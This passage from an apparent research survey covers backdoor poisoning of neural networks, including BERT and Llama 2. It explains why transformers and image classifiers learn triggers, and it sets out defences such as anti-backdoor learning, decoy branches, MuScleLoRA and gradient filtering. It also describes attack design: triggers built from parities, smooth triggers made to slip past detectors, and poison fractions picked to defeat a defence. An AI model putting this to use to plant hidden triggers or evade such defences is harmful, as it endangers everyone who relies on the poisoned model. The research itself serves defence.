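
Experiments with noisy inputs illustrate how much the poison fraction matters. Peters, Deng and colleagues (*Trapped by simplicity*, 2026) trained transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, on strings in which some bits had been flipped at random while the labels stayed correct. The transformers could recover parities of a few bits and majorities of a small, odd number of bits. They typically failed on randomly chosen rules, especially when the rule that best predicted the labels from the noisy strings was less sensitive to bit flips than the true rule.

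The same thing can happen to a conjunction. Suppose each bit flips with probability 5%, and strings are otherwise equally likely. A string that shows the full trigger had it before the noise with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the best prediction is to ignore the trigger. If 1% of the strings are poisoned before the noise, the odds that a string showing the full trigger originally had it rise to about 5,900 to one. The odds are still about ten to one with two bits wrong, and fall below even with three. The best prediction is then to treat a string as triggered even if up to two of the trigger's bits are wrong.

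### Which rules transformers learn

*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time. Both were trained on 30,000 random 40-bit strings. When the label was the parity of all 40 bits, the LSTMs learned the rule easily, but the transformers struggled even to fit the training data. When the label was the parity of only four bits, the transformers generalised well, while the LSTMs memorised the training strings and did little better than chance on new ones.

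Transformers can therefore learn a parity if it is short enough. With 50-bit strings, Bhattamishra and colleagues tested every possible rule on three bits, including parity and conjunction, and transformers learned them all even with 10% of the training labels wrong. With 100-bit strings and rules on five bits, the researchers could not get them to generalise well.

The three-bit conjunction holds for one string in eight, so it is not a rare trigger. An experiment on uniformly random strings can't test a 20-bit conjunction, because the training set would almost never contain a positive example. The case that transformers learn long conjunctions easily rests on the single neuron, the effect of poisoning, and theory about what makes parity hard.

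Bhattamishra and colleagues also tracked sensitivity during training. Given 1,000 strings with random labels, both transformers and LSTMs moved from less sensitive functions to more sensitive ones, which parallels the order in which networks fit sine waves. The transformers ended at lower sensitivity. However, they did not consistently do so on two collections of reviews labelled by sentiment, so the result may not carry over to ordinary text.

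### Why parity is hard

Hahn and Rofin explain the difficulty through sharpness, which measures how much a network's outputs change when its parameters move a tiny distance in a random direction. They proved that, for a sufficiently wide transformer with outputs of +1 or −1, sharpness on very long strings is at least roughly

average sensitivity / string length.

For the parity of the whole string, this ratio is 1 however long the string is, so even tiny changes to the parameters ruin the answers. For the 20-bit conjunction it is almost zero, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the same fragility. It doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is robust, though, because sharpness is averaged over all strings, and losing one answer in a million would barely change it.

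Hahn and Rofin's experiments agree with the theory. They trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, and sharpness rose steadily with length for parity. It was orders of magnitude lower, and hardly rose, for majority, copying the first bit and averaging the bits. In successful runs on 25-bit parity, the loss dropped suddenly just as sharpness shot up. They also trained transformers on part of the 1,024 possible ten-bit strings, labelled by random rules. The networks labelled the remaining strings using functions less sensitive than the true rules. As in the addition task, the bias affected only the cases that the training data didn't determine.

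Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* that, in an idealised transformer with random parameters, the number of strings on which no single flip changes the answer eventually exceeds a certain power of the string length. Parity has no such strings, and neither does the parity of a few bits, so random parameters almost never produce either rule on long enough inputs. The result doesn't rule out the 20-bit conjunction, because 99.998% of strings are at least two flips from the trigger, and no single flip changes the answer on those.

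Passing the test is only weak evidence that a rule is learnable, and a rule that fails can still be learnable. Copying the first bit fails, but transformers learn it reliably at moderate lengths. The result also assumes that the network's normalisation step has no small constant to prevent division by zero. Kövér and colleagues proved that, with that constant, a transformer with fixed parameters can't separate the two answers by a fixed margin for any non-constant rule, including the conjunction and parity, once strings are long enough.

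A preference for low sensitivity can even favour a trigger. In *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a small attention model on sequences whose labels it could predict either by looking for a special token or by taking a majority vote over common ones. When the special token appeared three times, the model relied on it. This rule had zero sensitivity, because replacing a single token could not remove all three copies. When the special token appeared once and the vote was lopsided, the vote was less sensitive, and the model used the vote instead. An attacker who repeats a trigger word might benefit from the same preference. However, a poisoned model must learn the trigger alongside the ordinary task, whereas this model could choose between two rules that always agreed in training.

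Vasudeva and colleagues also proved a weak spectral bias for simplified transformers in the lazy regime. The eigenvalues, which set the speed of learning, never increase from one even degree to the next or from one odd degree to the next.

### Rare triggers built from parities

An attacker could make a trigger that is both rare and parity-like. The attacker would divide the 100 bits into 20 groups of five and have the trigger fire only when the product of the bits in every group is +1. Like the conjunction, it fires on one string in 1,048,576, and its average sensitivity is only 0.0002. But no set of fewer than five bits is correlated with whether it fires, and finding even one group means finding a five-bit parity among 100 bits, the size at which Bhattamishra and colleagues' transformers failed. The obstacle to learning this trigger is finding the rule, and average sensitivity does not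 measure that difficulty.

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) finds a similar gap in tree tensor networks, a different kind of model. For parity on n bits, the loss has no false minima of the kind the analysis covers, so there is always a path that lowers the loss. From a half-learned state, however, any such path has order at least n/2, while ordinary gradient descent follows only first-order slopes.

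Intermediate steps can make parity much easier to learn. Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer to write down the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, so that each step combined one new bit with the previous answer. Sharpness stayed low even for strings of about 300 bits. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) proves that parity, AND and OR on a few bits can meet the same condition for learnability, under either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. A language model that writes out its reasoning might therefore learn parity-like triggers that a model answering in one step would fail to learn.

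## Image classifiers trained on poisoned data

Photographs are harder to analyse exactly than strings of bits, but researchers can poison a collection of them and record what a network learns at each stage of training. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave the first well-known demonstration of a backdoor in an image classifier. In its scenario, a customer pays someone else to train a network and accepts the result if it is accurate enough on held-out pictures. The customer chooses the architecture, so a dishonest trainer can't add a separate trigger detector. The network's ordinary weights have to detect the trigger, and Gu and colleagues achieved this mainly by adding poisoned examples to the training data.

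"BadNets" describes a classifier of US street signs that classified a stop sign with a special sticker as a speed limit sign. Triggers such as a yellow Post-it note worked reliably, and accuracy on clean pictures fell by less than 1%. After the network was retrained to recognise Swedish signs, its accuracy was still 25% lower on average when the trigger was present. In an earlier attack that the paper cites, poisoning 10% of the data made a network misclassify a target class 99% of the time, but any test on ordinary pictures would have exposed the attack.

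Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone found a way to prevent adversarial examples. They point out that recognising a property of an input and treating inputs that have it differently is a normal use of a neural network.

### How quickly networks learn the trigger

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) found that networks fit poisoned pictures before clean ones, the opposite of what would be expected if sharp, rare exceptions took longest to learn. (A different group wrote the survey *Backdoor Learning*.) They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and trained a small image classifier, WideResNet-16-1, on each poisoned set. Among the attacks, BadNets stamps a small grid on the picture, Blend mixes a second pattern into the whole image, SIG superimposes a sine wave on the pixels, and Dynamic generates a different trigger for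 each picture.

For all nine attacks, the average loss fell much faster on poisoned pictures than on clean ones in the first few epochs. For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned pictures was almost zero after two of the 100 epochs. SIG and two attacks that target the network's internal features were slower.

The poison fraction explains part of this. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, 5,000 per class, so poisoning 10% of them produces as many triggered pictures as there are pictures of ships. The triggered pictures are also much more alike than the ship pictures, because they share a trigger and a label. At that density, the delay that Basri and colleagues found for sparse data hardly applies.

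Smaller poison fractions are a better test. With the BadNets attack, the loss on poisoned images fell more slowly when 1% of the data was poisoned than at 5% or 10%. But in a separate comparison of six attacks, four had success rates close to 100% with only 0.5% of the data poisoned, or 250 images. Two of the strongest attacks, Trojan and Dynamic, could succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images.

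Li and colleagues argue that a successful attack needs a trigger that is easy to learn, since otherwise the attacker would have to poison far more of the data. Researchers publish attacks that work, so the nine attacks provide little evidence about triggers that are hard to learn, such as those built from five-bit parities. The group also trained the attacked networks without data augmentation, the standard practice of randomly cropping, flipping or otherwise altering the training pictures, because augmentation weakens backdoors.

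### A defence that uses the gap

If networks learn poisoned pictures unusually fast, a developer can use the speed to find them. Li and colleagues' defence has four stages:

1. For the first 20 epochs, train on all the pictures but hold each one's loss near a threshold of 0.5. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the picture's label, so the threshold corresponds to p ≈ 0.61. When a picture's loss drops below it, the method reverses the sign of that picture's loss, and gradient descent then pushes the loss back up. Clean pictures stay near the threshold, while the loss on poisoned ones drops fast enough to escape it.
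2. Rank the pictures by loss and set aside the lowest 1%, which is 500 pictures on CIFAR-10.
3. Train normally on the full set for 60 epochs to recover accuracy.
4. For the last 20 epochs, raise the loss on the 500 suspects while lowering it on the rest.

The threshold in the first stage is essential. In a BadNets test on CIFAR-10, it raised the share of suspects that were actually poisoned from 26% to 100%. Without it, the suspects included many clean pictures, because the network had also learned those well by epoch 20.

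The fourth stage can undo the effect of 5,000 poisoned pictures using only 500 of them, because the classifier learns the same link between trigger and label from every poisoned picture. When those 500 were instead deleted and the classifier was retrained from scratch, the attack success rate stayed at 100%, with the other 4,500 still in the training set.

Averaged over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the defence cut the success rate from 97.7% to 7.7%, while accuracy on clean pictures rose slightly, from 83.6% to 84.8%. It was weakest against an attack that builds its trigger from ordinary image features, which still succeeded 29.8% of the time, and against Dynamic (18.5%) and Blend (16.2%). The researchers suspect that blended patterns resemble artefacts found in clean pictures. For comparison, they also ran Tran and colleagues' spectral signatures, which reliably found the poisoned pictures for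 BadNets and Trojan but did poorly on four attacks whose triggers cover the whole image.

Later tests were less favourable to the defence. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with 11,492 pairings of attacks and defences, examined an attack that alters only pictures that already carry the target label. When 10% of the data was poisoned, all 500 pictures the defence flagged were poisoned. An attacker could defeat the defence by poisoning only 5%, because none of the flagged pictures were then poisoned, and the last stage made the network unlearn clean pictures and left the backdoor in place.

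The defence can also reduce accuracy when there is no attack. Li and colleagues reported that accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 fell only from 89.1% to 88.4%, but Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, measured a fall from about 91% to 70%. They attribute such losses to the way methods of this kind always treat some of the data as poisoned, even when none is.

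### When the poisoned pictures are slower

Wu and colleagues also compared how quickly networks learned poisoned and clean pictures under three attacks, varying the poison fraction and the strength of the trigger. In most settings the network again learned poisoned pictures faster, and the gap grew as either factor increased. But in some BadNets runs the loss fell more slowly on poisoned pictures than on clean ones, and the backdoor still reached a high success rate by the end of training.

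They think data augmentation is the likely cause, because a small patch may not survive the random changes to the training pictures. If so, Li and colleagues observed that speed partly because they left augmentation out. In the slow runs, the network still learned the trigger before training ended, so the delay gave no protection.

Zhu and colleagues took three vision transformers already trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and fine-tuned them on data poisoned with BadNets. When 1% of the data was poisoned, the attack succeeded 97% of the time on the largest model but only about 0.2% of the time on the two smaller ones, which did not learn the trigger. At 10%, it succeeded at least 97% of the time on all three. This is consistent with Fridovich-Keil and colleagues' finding that wider networks fit a given wave more easily, and it suggests that small models can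 fail to learn a trigger from an amount of poison that is enough for larger ones. However, the experiment tested only one attack on one family of models.

Wu and colleagues examined the gradients, the directions in which each example pushes the parameters, to find out why networks learn poisoned pictures quickly. For each parameter, they divided the square of the average gradient by its variance across examples, which gives a high value when the examples push in similar directions. The values were far higher for poisoned pictures than for clean ones, especially early in training, probably because poisoned pictures all push towards one label while clean pictures push towards ten. Poisoned pictures also had larger individual gradients, but when they made up only 0.1% of the training data, there were too few to dominate the updates.

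The benchmark also shows that a backdoor's sensitivity to small parameter changes depends on the kind of trigger. Rahaman and colleagues' experiments suggested that such changes should damage a backdoor before ordinary behaviour, but many backdoors are not that fragile. Wu and colleagues measured this sensitivity through the curvature of the loss. For several attacks that use the same trigger on every picture, including SIG, the loss was less sharply curved on poisoned pictures than on clean ones. The loss could be very sharp for attacks that tailor the trigger to each picture, and it was also sharp for BadNets, although BadNets uses a fixed trigger.

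Networks may also learn a broader trigger than the attacker intended. On CIFAR-10, a backdoor trained with a patch in one top corner could also respond to a patch in the other top corner, but not to one at the bottom. The poisoned examples covered only one position, so an inductive bias seems to have broadened the backdoor rather than removed it. This pattern did not appear on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

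### Why simplicity can favour the trigger

A preference for simple features can make a network more likely to use a trigger. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which a simple feature and a complex one both predicted the label. In one, each image had a handwritten digit stacked on a photograph of a vehicle. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, so a network could learn to classify the images from either half.

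The trained networks used only the digits. Shuffling the digits among test images reduced accuracy to about chance, while shuffling the vehicles hardly changed it. In synthetic data, networks relied on the simplest sufficient feature even when a more complex one predicted the labels better. The researchers measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces needed in the boundary between classes. By that measure a trigger can be very simple, since one straight cut is enough to separate inputs with a strong, fixed pattern from those without it.

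The comparison with backdoors is closest for attacks that leave the labels correct. In a picture of a ship with a trigger and the label "ship", both the ship and the trigger predict the label, and a network with simplicity bias may prefer the trigger. When the attacker changes the label, as in BadNets, the trigger is the only useful evidence for the new label. To fit photographs of ships labelled "aeroplane", the network must either learn the trigger or memorise each altered picture, which is harder.

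The clean pictures have no trigger, so the network still has to learn to recognise ships and aeroplanes by their shapes. Wu and colleagues interpret their loss curves as evidence that the network learns the simple mapping from trigger to label before the harder mappings from objects to classes. Frequency measurements inside a poisoned text classifier support a similar account.

### Telling a trigger from a real feature

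Some useful features are as simple as triggers. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that without assumptions about the data, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a strong natural feature. Suppose a country puts yellow squares on some of its speed-limit signs. A network trained on photographs of those signs would learn that a yellow square means "speed limit", much as it would from the attacker's photographs. The attacker's square is a backdoor because of how the pictures got into the collection, and the pixels and labels don't contain that information.

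"Rethinking Backdoor Attacks" assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data, then looks for the examples that contain it. Other defences also depend on assumptions, which are not always stated. Tran and colleagues assume that poisoned pictures form a separate cluster in the network's features, and Li and colleagues assume that the network learns them first. Either assumption can fail, because an attacker can choose a trigger that violates it and clean data can contain features that satisfy it.

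This also limits what changing the bias could achieve. If developers trained networks not to rely on any simple feature that predicts a label unusually well, the networks would lose some legitimate features along with the triggers.

### A decoy for the trigger

Zhu and colleagues' defence uses simplicity bias to draw the backdoor into a part of the network that the developer can remove. They add a shallow branch from the classifier's input straight to its final layer. If a trigger is easier to learn than real objects, the shallow branch should learn it first.

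In a preliminary test, the researchers gave the shallow branch and the main network equal weight and trained them together on CIFAR-10 under five attacks. In the early epochs, the shallow branch had a higher attack success rate and lower accuracy on clean images than the main network. The error signals reaching the two started at about the same size. Within six epochs, the signal from poisoned images was more than 20 times as large in the shallow branch as in the main network for BadNets, and more than 1,000 times as large for SIG. For clean images, the ratio stayed near one.

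The separation doesn't last. Zhu and colleagues note that, left alone, the main network eventually learns the backdoor too. They therefore add several pressures after the first epoch:

- Two terms in the loss push the branches towards different internal features and different predictions for the same picture.
- A third term keeps the shallow branch close to what it learned in the previous epoch, and a fourth keeps each branch away from what the other had learned.
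- For each picture, the less confident branch gets more weight in the combined prediction. This gives the main network a chance to learn easy clean pictures that the shallow branch has already picked up.

After training, the developer deletes the shallow branch. On a larger classifier, ResNet-18, this reduced the average success rate of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from 94.5% to 0.4%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell from 94.5% to 93.4%. In the same comparison, Li and colleagues' defence left the attacks with an average success rate of 28.2%.

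The decoy alone doesn't provide this protection. Five attacks on WideResNet-16-1 succeeded 90.8% of the time on average when the shallow branch was in place without the four extra terms, compared with 0.5% when all four were included. Removing only the term that keeps the branches away from each other's earlier learning raised the success rate of BadNets from zero to 99.7%. Simplicity bias determines which branch learns the trigger first, but the added terms are needed to stop the other branch from learning it.

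The researchers also tested attackers who knew about the defence. One optimised the triggers to make the network slow to learn them, and another made them hard for the shallow branch in particular to learn. Both attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time in the full or main network without the defence, and no more than 0.01% of the time with it. The attackers had tuned their triggers on a substitute network, and the tuning did not carry over to a network that started from different random parameters. A third attacker, who made the features of poisoned pictures resemble those of clean ones, succeeded 1.9% of the time. The researchers did not consider attackers who control the training process, as Gu and colleagues' dishonest trainer does.

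The defence is also sensitive to the size of the decoy. On WideResNet-16-1, a shallow decoy with two blocks of layers held WaNet, an attack that subtly warps the picture, to a 1.3% success rate. With one block the attack succeeded 81.7% of the time, and with three blocks 80.4%. The Dynamic attack showed a similar pattern, but the BadNets and Blend attacks failed at every size. For Dynamic, the smaller decoy could not learn the complicated trigger reliably, while the larger one learned it with such high confidence that the weighting rule sent the poisoned pictures back to the main network. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate, and so has no direct way to find the right size.

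## Frequency measurements inside a poisoned text classifier

Loss curves show that networks often learn a trigger before the ordinary task. To find out why, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured function frequency in a poisoned language model in *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space*. They trained BERT, a transformer that researchers often adapt to classification, on the 6,920 training sentences of SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. In one version the trigger was a set of meaningless words, "cf", "mn", "bb" and "tq", and in the other it was the sentence "I watch this 3D movie". All the poisoned examples had the same target label.

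Text has no obvious frequency, but a language model converts each word into a list of numbers called an embedding, so a sentence becomes a point in a space with many dimensions. The model's output is a function of that point and, like any other function, has low- and high-frequency parts.

### Two mappings

Wu and colleagues divided the network's behaviour into a clean mapping, from ordinary sentences to their correct labels, and a backdoor mapping, from triggered sentences to the target label. They analysed each with the filter that Xu and colleagues had applied to images. The low-frequency part of the output for sentence i is a weighted average,

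yᵢ(low) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ yⱼ / Σⱼ wᵢⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = exp(−dᵢⱼ²/8)

and dᵢⱼ is the distance between the embeddings of sentences i and j. The high-frequency part is whatever remains of yᵢ. Dividing the size of each part by the size of the whole output gives a low-frequency ratio and a high-frequency ratio. If the output changes slowly, nearby sentences have similar outputs, averaging alters little, and the low-frequency ratio is close to 1.

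Low frequencies dominated both mappings. The backdoor mapping's low-frequency ratio stayed near 1 throughout training, above that of the clean mapping. The clean mapping's high-frequency ratio rose gradually during training, while the backdoor mapping's was typically about a hundred times smaller. The low-frequency error on triggered sentences fluctuated at first, then dropped quickly, well before the error on clean sentences did.

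Wu and colleagues conclude that networks learn backdoors fast because backdoors are low-frequency. If so, spectral bias helps the attacker, and the protective argument is wrong about the direction of the effect.

### What the split leaves out

The finding about speed is consistent with the loss curves for poisoned images. The explanation is less certain, because the way the researchers split the data almost guarantees that the backdoor mapping will have a low frequency.

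Every triggered sentence has the same correct output, so a network that has learned the backdoor perfectly gives the same output c for all of them. Any weighted average of these outputs is also c, so the low-frequency part is c and the high-frequency part is zero. The ratios are therefore exactly 1 and 0, whatever the trigger is and however the sentences are arranged. The clean mapping has to produce two different labels, so its high-frequency ratio can't be zero. A fairer comparison would use only clean sentences with a positive label, whose low-frequency ratio should also be close to 1 once the network classifies them well.

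A backdoored function changes abruptly between "a dull film", which the network classifies as negative, and "a dull cf film", which it classifies as positive. The first sentence belongs to the clean half of the data and the second to the triggered half, so neither half's mapping includes the jump.

The low-frequency ratio can depend heavily on whether groups of sentences are filtered separately or together. Suppose a network outputs −1 for a group of negative sentences and +1 for the same sentences with the trigger added. If each group is filtered separately, its low-frequency ratio is 1. Now suppose the groups are filtered together, and each sentence's only close neighbour is its other version, with a weight of 0.8 against 1 for the sentence itself. The low-frequency part for an untriggered sentence is then (−1 + 0.8)/1.8, or about −0.11, and the high-frequency part is the remaining −0.89.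 The low-frequency ratio drops from 1 to 0.11, although the network is the same.

This objection is an inference from Wu and colleagues' formulas, and they don't discuss it. It assumes that they filtered the two halves separately, as their description suggests. But they calculate the high-frequency error by dividing by the size of the labels' high-frequency part, which is zero for a constant label. They don't explain how they handled this, so their actual calculation may have been somewhat different.

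Later work involving some of the same researchers comes close to the objection. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, call the backdoor a simple "many-to-one" mapping, unlike the "many-to-many" clean mapping. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProtegoFed*, likewise link the backdoor's low frequency to every triggered input leading to the target. Both groups treat the many-to-one mapping as a property of backdoors in general, but it depends on the attacker's choice of target. In an attack that Gu and colleagues introduced, the trigger moves each picture to the next class, so a picture from class 3 gets label 4. The triggered outputs are then as varied as the clean ones, and the two mappings should have similar frequency ratios.

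Zhao and colleagues also tried a less uniform backdoor, which paired one trigger with four different outputs. The attack succeeded only 0.75% of the time, even without a defence. They interpret this as evidence that high-frequency backdoors are hard to learn. But if the output was chosen at random from the four, a learner with no spectral bias could not have predicted it either. An attack that shifts every class by one would be a better test, because its outputs vary but remain predictable.

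### Measuring the boundary

One way to include the jump is to filter clean sentences together with their triggered versions. The triggers would have to replace words instead of being inserted, because the filter compares sentences position by position. A word inserted near the start shifts every later word and makes two almost identical sentences look far apart.

The blending method that Fridovich-Keil and colleagues used on images could also be adapted to text. A tester would move gradually from the embedding of a negative sentence to the embedding of the same sentence with the trigger added, recording the output at each step, and then do the same between negative and positive sentences without triggers. If the output changed much more abruptly on the way to the trigger, the backdoor would be high-frequency in the sense that the protective argument depends on. Average sensitivity could not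 show whether this is true, because it is tiny for any sufficiently rare trigger, no matter how sharp the boundary is.

A related measurement exists for images. Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Smoothing*, started from the intuition that a triggered picture sits close to pictures of its original class, so the network's decisions around it should be unstable. They tested this by adding random noise to a picture 250 times and recording the predicted classes. Their measure is the entropy of the predictions,

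W = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of noisy copies that the network assigns to class k. W is 0 if all the copies get the same label and about 0.69 if they divide equally between two.

On small pictures of clothing and on CIFAR-10, W was lower around triggered pictures than around clean ones, the reverse of what the intuition suggests. The network's output was smoother around triggered pictures when the trigger was more reliable. For CIFAR-10, the researchers stopped training early, at about 60% accuracy on clean pictures, to keep overfitting from affecting the result. This may have exaggerated the difference, because a network's predictions on clean pictures change more easily when they are less certain.

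Random noise rarely removes a trigger, so this experiment also stays mostly on the triggered side of the boundary. It does show that a backdoor can survive small disturbances. Smoothness is not unique to backdoors. Grosse and colleagues found that some adversarial perturbations also move pictures into smooth regions, including perturbations that a defence had reconstructed as "triggers" from unpoisoned networks.

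### Slowing the backdoor down

Wu and colleagues used their frequency findings to design a defence called MuScleLoRA, short for multi-scale low-rank adaptation. The developer trains on the poisoned data but changes the training in three ways:

- **Low-rank updates.** The developer freezes the original weights and learns a correction to them, written as the product of two thin tables of numbers. For a table of 768 by 768 weights in BERT, an inner dimension of 8 reduces the adjustable numbers from 589,824 to 12,288. A model with less room to change should find it harder to learn a backdoor as well as the task.
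- **Rescaling.** In one late layer, the method multiplies the eight numbers that pass between the thin tables by factors from 1 to 28. Stretching an input lowers the frequency that the next stage has to fit. For example, sin(28x) is a fast function of x but a slow function of u = 28x. This should help the network learn the clean mapping, which the researchers consider the higher-frequency one.
- **Gradient alignment.** The developer keeps a few dozen trusted examples and calculates the gradient on them at every step. The method then turns the gradient from the untrusted data towards the trusted one.

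The alignment rule is

ĝ = (1 − μ) × (|g · g_c| / ‖g_c‖²) g_c + μ g,

where g is the gradient from the untrusted data, g_c the gradient from the trusted examples, and ĝ the one used for the update. For BERT, μ rises from 0 to 0.1 during training. For larger models, including Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, it stays at 0. In that case g_c alone sets the direction, and the untrusted data affect only the size of the step. Llama 2 therefore takes its direction at every step from a pool of just 128 trusted examples.

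The researchers report that the defence lowers the average attack success rate to below 15%. Across four attacks on each of four datasets, BERT's average was about 11%, but the figures for SST-2 were higher:

- 12.9% for the inserted words
- 19.0% for the inserted sentence
- 25.1% for a trigger based on sentence structure
- 33.2% for a trigger based on biblical style

Accuracy on clean SST-2 sentences fell from about 91% to 87%. Some of the remaining "successes" are probably ordinary mistakes, since a classifier that is wrong 13% of the time will sometimes give the target label by accident.

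Wu and colleagues suggest that the style trigger did better because its backdoor mapping has a higher frequency, so that rescaling helps the network learn it. But the style attack also has a single target label, so its triggered half should look just as constant. Their explanation makes more sense if "frequency" includes the boundary between biblical and ordinary prose, which they did not measure.

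They also tested the parts of the defence separately. The table gives attack success rates for BERT on SST-2 and on AG News, a set of news items in four categories.

| Parts used | Words, SST-2 | Sentence, SST-2 | Sentence, AG News | Clean accuracy (words, SST-2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 99.9% | 100% | 91.3% |
| Low-rank updates | 65.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 89.1% |
| Gradient alignment | 90.1% | 100% | 100% | 91.4% |
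| Low-rank and rescaling | 42.8% | 75.2% | 99.9% | 87.6% |
| Low-rank and alignment | 24.9% | 20.1% | 4.1% | 83.2% |
| All three | 12.9% | 19.0% | 3.9% | 86.5% |

Rescaling is the part of the defence most directly based on the frequency analysis. Without trusted data, it weakened the attacks on SST-2 but hardly affected the sentence trigger on AG News. Its clearest benefit in the full defence was recovering some of the accuracy lost to the other two parts. On Llama 2, low-rank updates and rescaling slowed the backdoor early in training, but the model still learned it quickly later.

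The trusted examples don't have to come from the same source as the training data. For SST-2, longer film reviews from another collection worked nearly as well. Accuracy on clean inputs falls more when a model has to write answers instead of choosing a label. When Wu, Cheng and colleagues applied MuScleLoRA to Llama 2 on trivia questions, it stopped the attacks, but accuracy on clean questions fell from about 63% to 40%.

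### Finding poisoned examples by their gradients

That loss of accuracy led them to develop GraCeFul, which removes poisoned examples before training. It calculates each example's gradient in the model's last layer and applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a table of numbers as a sum of waves across its rows and columns. It keeps the 1/64 of the waves with the lowest frequencies, uses them to sort the examples into two clusters, and deletes the smaller cluster. GraCeFul found nearly all the poisoned examples without any trusted data, but it assumes that they are a minority.

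Zhao and colleagues adapted the idea to federated training, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Poisoned examples may be scattered among the organisations, so each may have too few to recognise the pattern. When 25 participants each applied GraCeFul separately to a question-answering dataset with 10% poison, it detected only 68% of the examples containing trigger words, and the attack still succeeded about 80% of the time.

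In ProtegoFed, each participant clusters its gradients and sends the centre of its largest cluster to a central server. The server clusters these centres and returns the average of the largest group. Each participant then repeats its clustering with that average included and trains only on the examples that fall in the same cluster as the average. The method found 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples in the main tests and cut the success rate of all four attacks to zero on four datasets. With clean data, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The method fails if the same kind of poison dominates most participants' data.

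Both methods measure frequency across the rows and columns of a gradient table, which is different from function frequency and image frequency. The order of those rows and columns is largely arbitrary, so a slow wave across them doesn't show how quickly the network's output changes with its input. The transform in ProtegoFed may not contribute to the result. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, the method keeps every wave, and the complete transform preserves all distances and angles between gradients, so clustering that depends on those distances should give essentially the same answer without the transform. The results are good evidence that poisoned examples push the parameters in a distinctive direction, as the gradient measurements in *BackdoorBench* also suggested, but they don't confirm that backdoors are low-frequency functions.

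### High and low frequencies in the picture

Wu and colleagues associate backdoors with low frequencies, whereas an earlier study of images, *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2021), associated them with high ones. The two results are compatible because the image study concerns brightness across the pixels. It applied the cosine transform to pictures with and without triggers. Natural pictures consist mostly of gradual changes in brightness, while the triggered ones had conspicuous high-frequency components. A pasted patch has sharp edges, and blending two unrelated pictures makes neighbouring pixels less alike. Triggers produced by image generators contain high frequencies because of how the generators enlarge a coarse image.

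The researchers trained a detector to separate clean pictures from pictures they had altered with random blocks, noise, shadows or blends. It never saw the attackers' triggers in training, but it detected an average of 98.5% of the triggered pictures across three datasets. On CIFAR-10 it detected 90.5% of pictures with the BadNets trigger, compared with 1.4% for a detector that worked on the raw pixels. Half the test pictures were clean, so the reported accuracy implies a false alarm rate of about 2% on CIFAR-10 and 12% on German road signs.

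Zeng and colleagues then designed a trigger to avoid detection. Starting with a blank pattern, they calculated how each picture would have to change for a trained classifier to choose the target label, removed the high frequencies from that change and added the rest to the pattern. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, this smooth trigger succeeded 97.25% of the time, and accuracy on clean pictures fell by only about one point. Triggers made by blurring existing patterns succeeded about 76% of the time on average. Later attackers have also built triggers from low image frequencies.

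After further training on pictures with the smooth trigger, the detector could cut that attack's success rate to about 20%. It also caught 89% of pictures with other blurred triggers it had not seen. Training on simpler blurred patterns had not generalised this way, so the developer needed an example of a strong smooth trigger to defend against weaker ones.

The network learned the trigger quickly even after high frequencies were removed from the picture. The smooth trigger succeeded about 95% of the time within one epoch, when the network's accuracy on its training data was still below 30%.

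## A single neuron whose poisoning can be solved exactly

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) derive a formula for how strong a trigger must be when poison is scarce, for a classifier with a single trainable neuron. The experiments with pictures and text don't yield such a formula because each covered only a few poison fractions. In the single-neuron model, an attacker can use a much weaker trigger if the classifier learns its features than if the features are frozen, and the gap widens as poison becomes rarer.

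### The data and the neuron

The clean data form two clouds of points, labelled +1 and −1 and centred at μ and −μ. Both clouds have the same Gaussian noise. The attacker takes a fraction π of the points labelled +1, moves each one a distance α in a fixed direction v, and changes its label to −1. The direction v corresponds to the yellow square on the stop sign, and α is the trigger's strength. Because π is a fraction of one class only, π = 1% means the attacker has poisoned 0.5% of all the data.

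The classifier computes

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

and answers with the sign of f. The term w·x is an ordinary linear classifier. The next term measures how far x lies along the direction u, squares that distance and multiplies it by β/2. Training minimises the average squared difference between f(x) and the label. The model assumes unlimited data from the poisoned distribution, so chance patterns in a small sample play no part.

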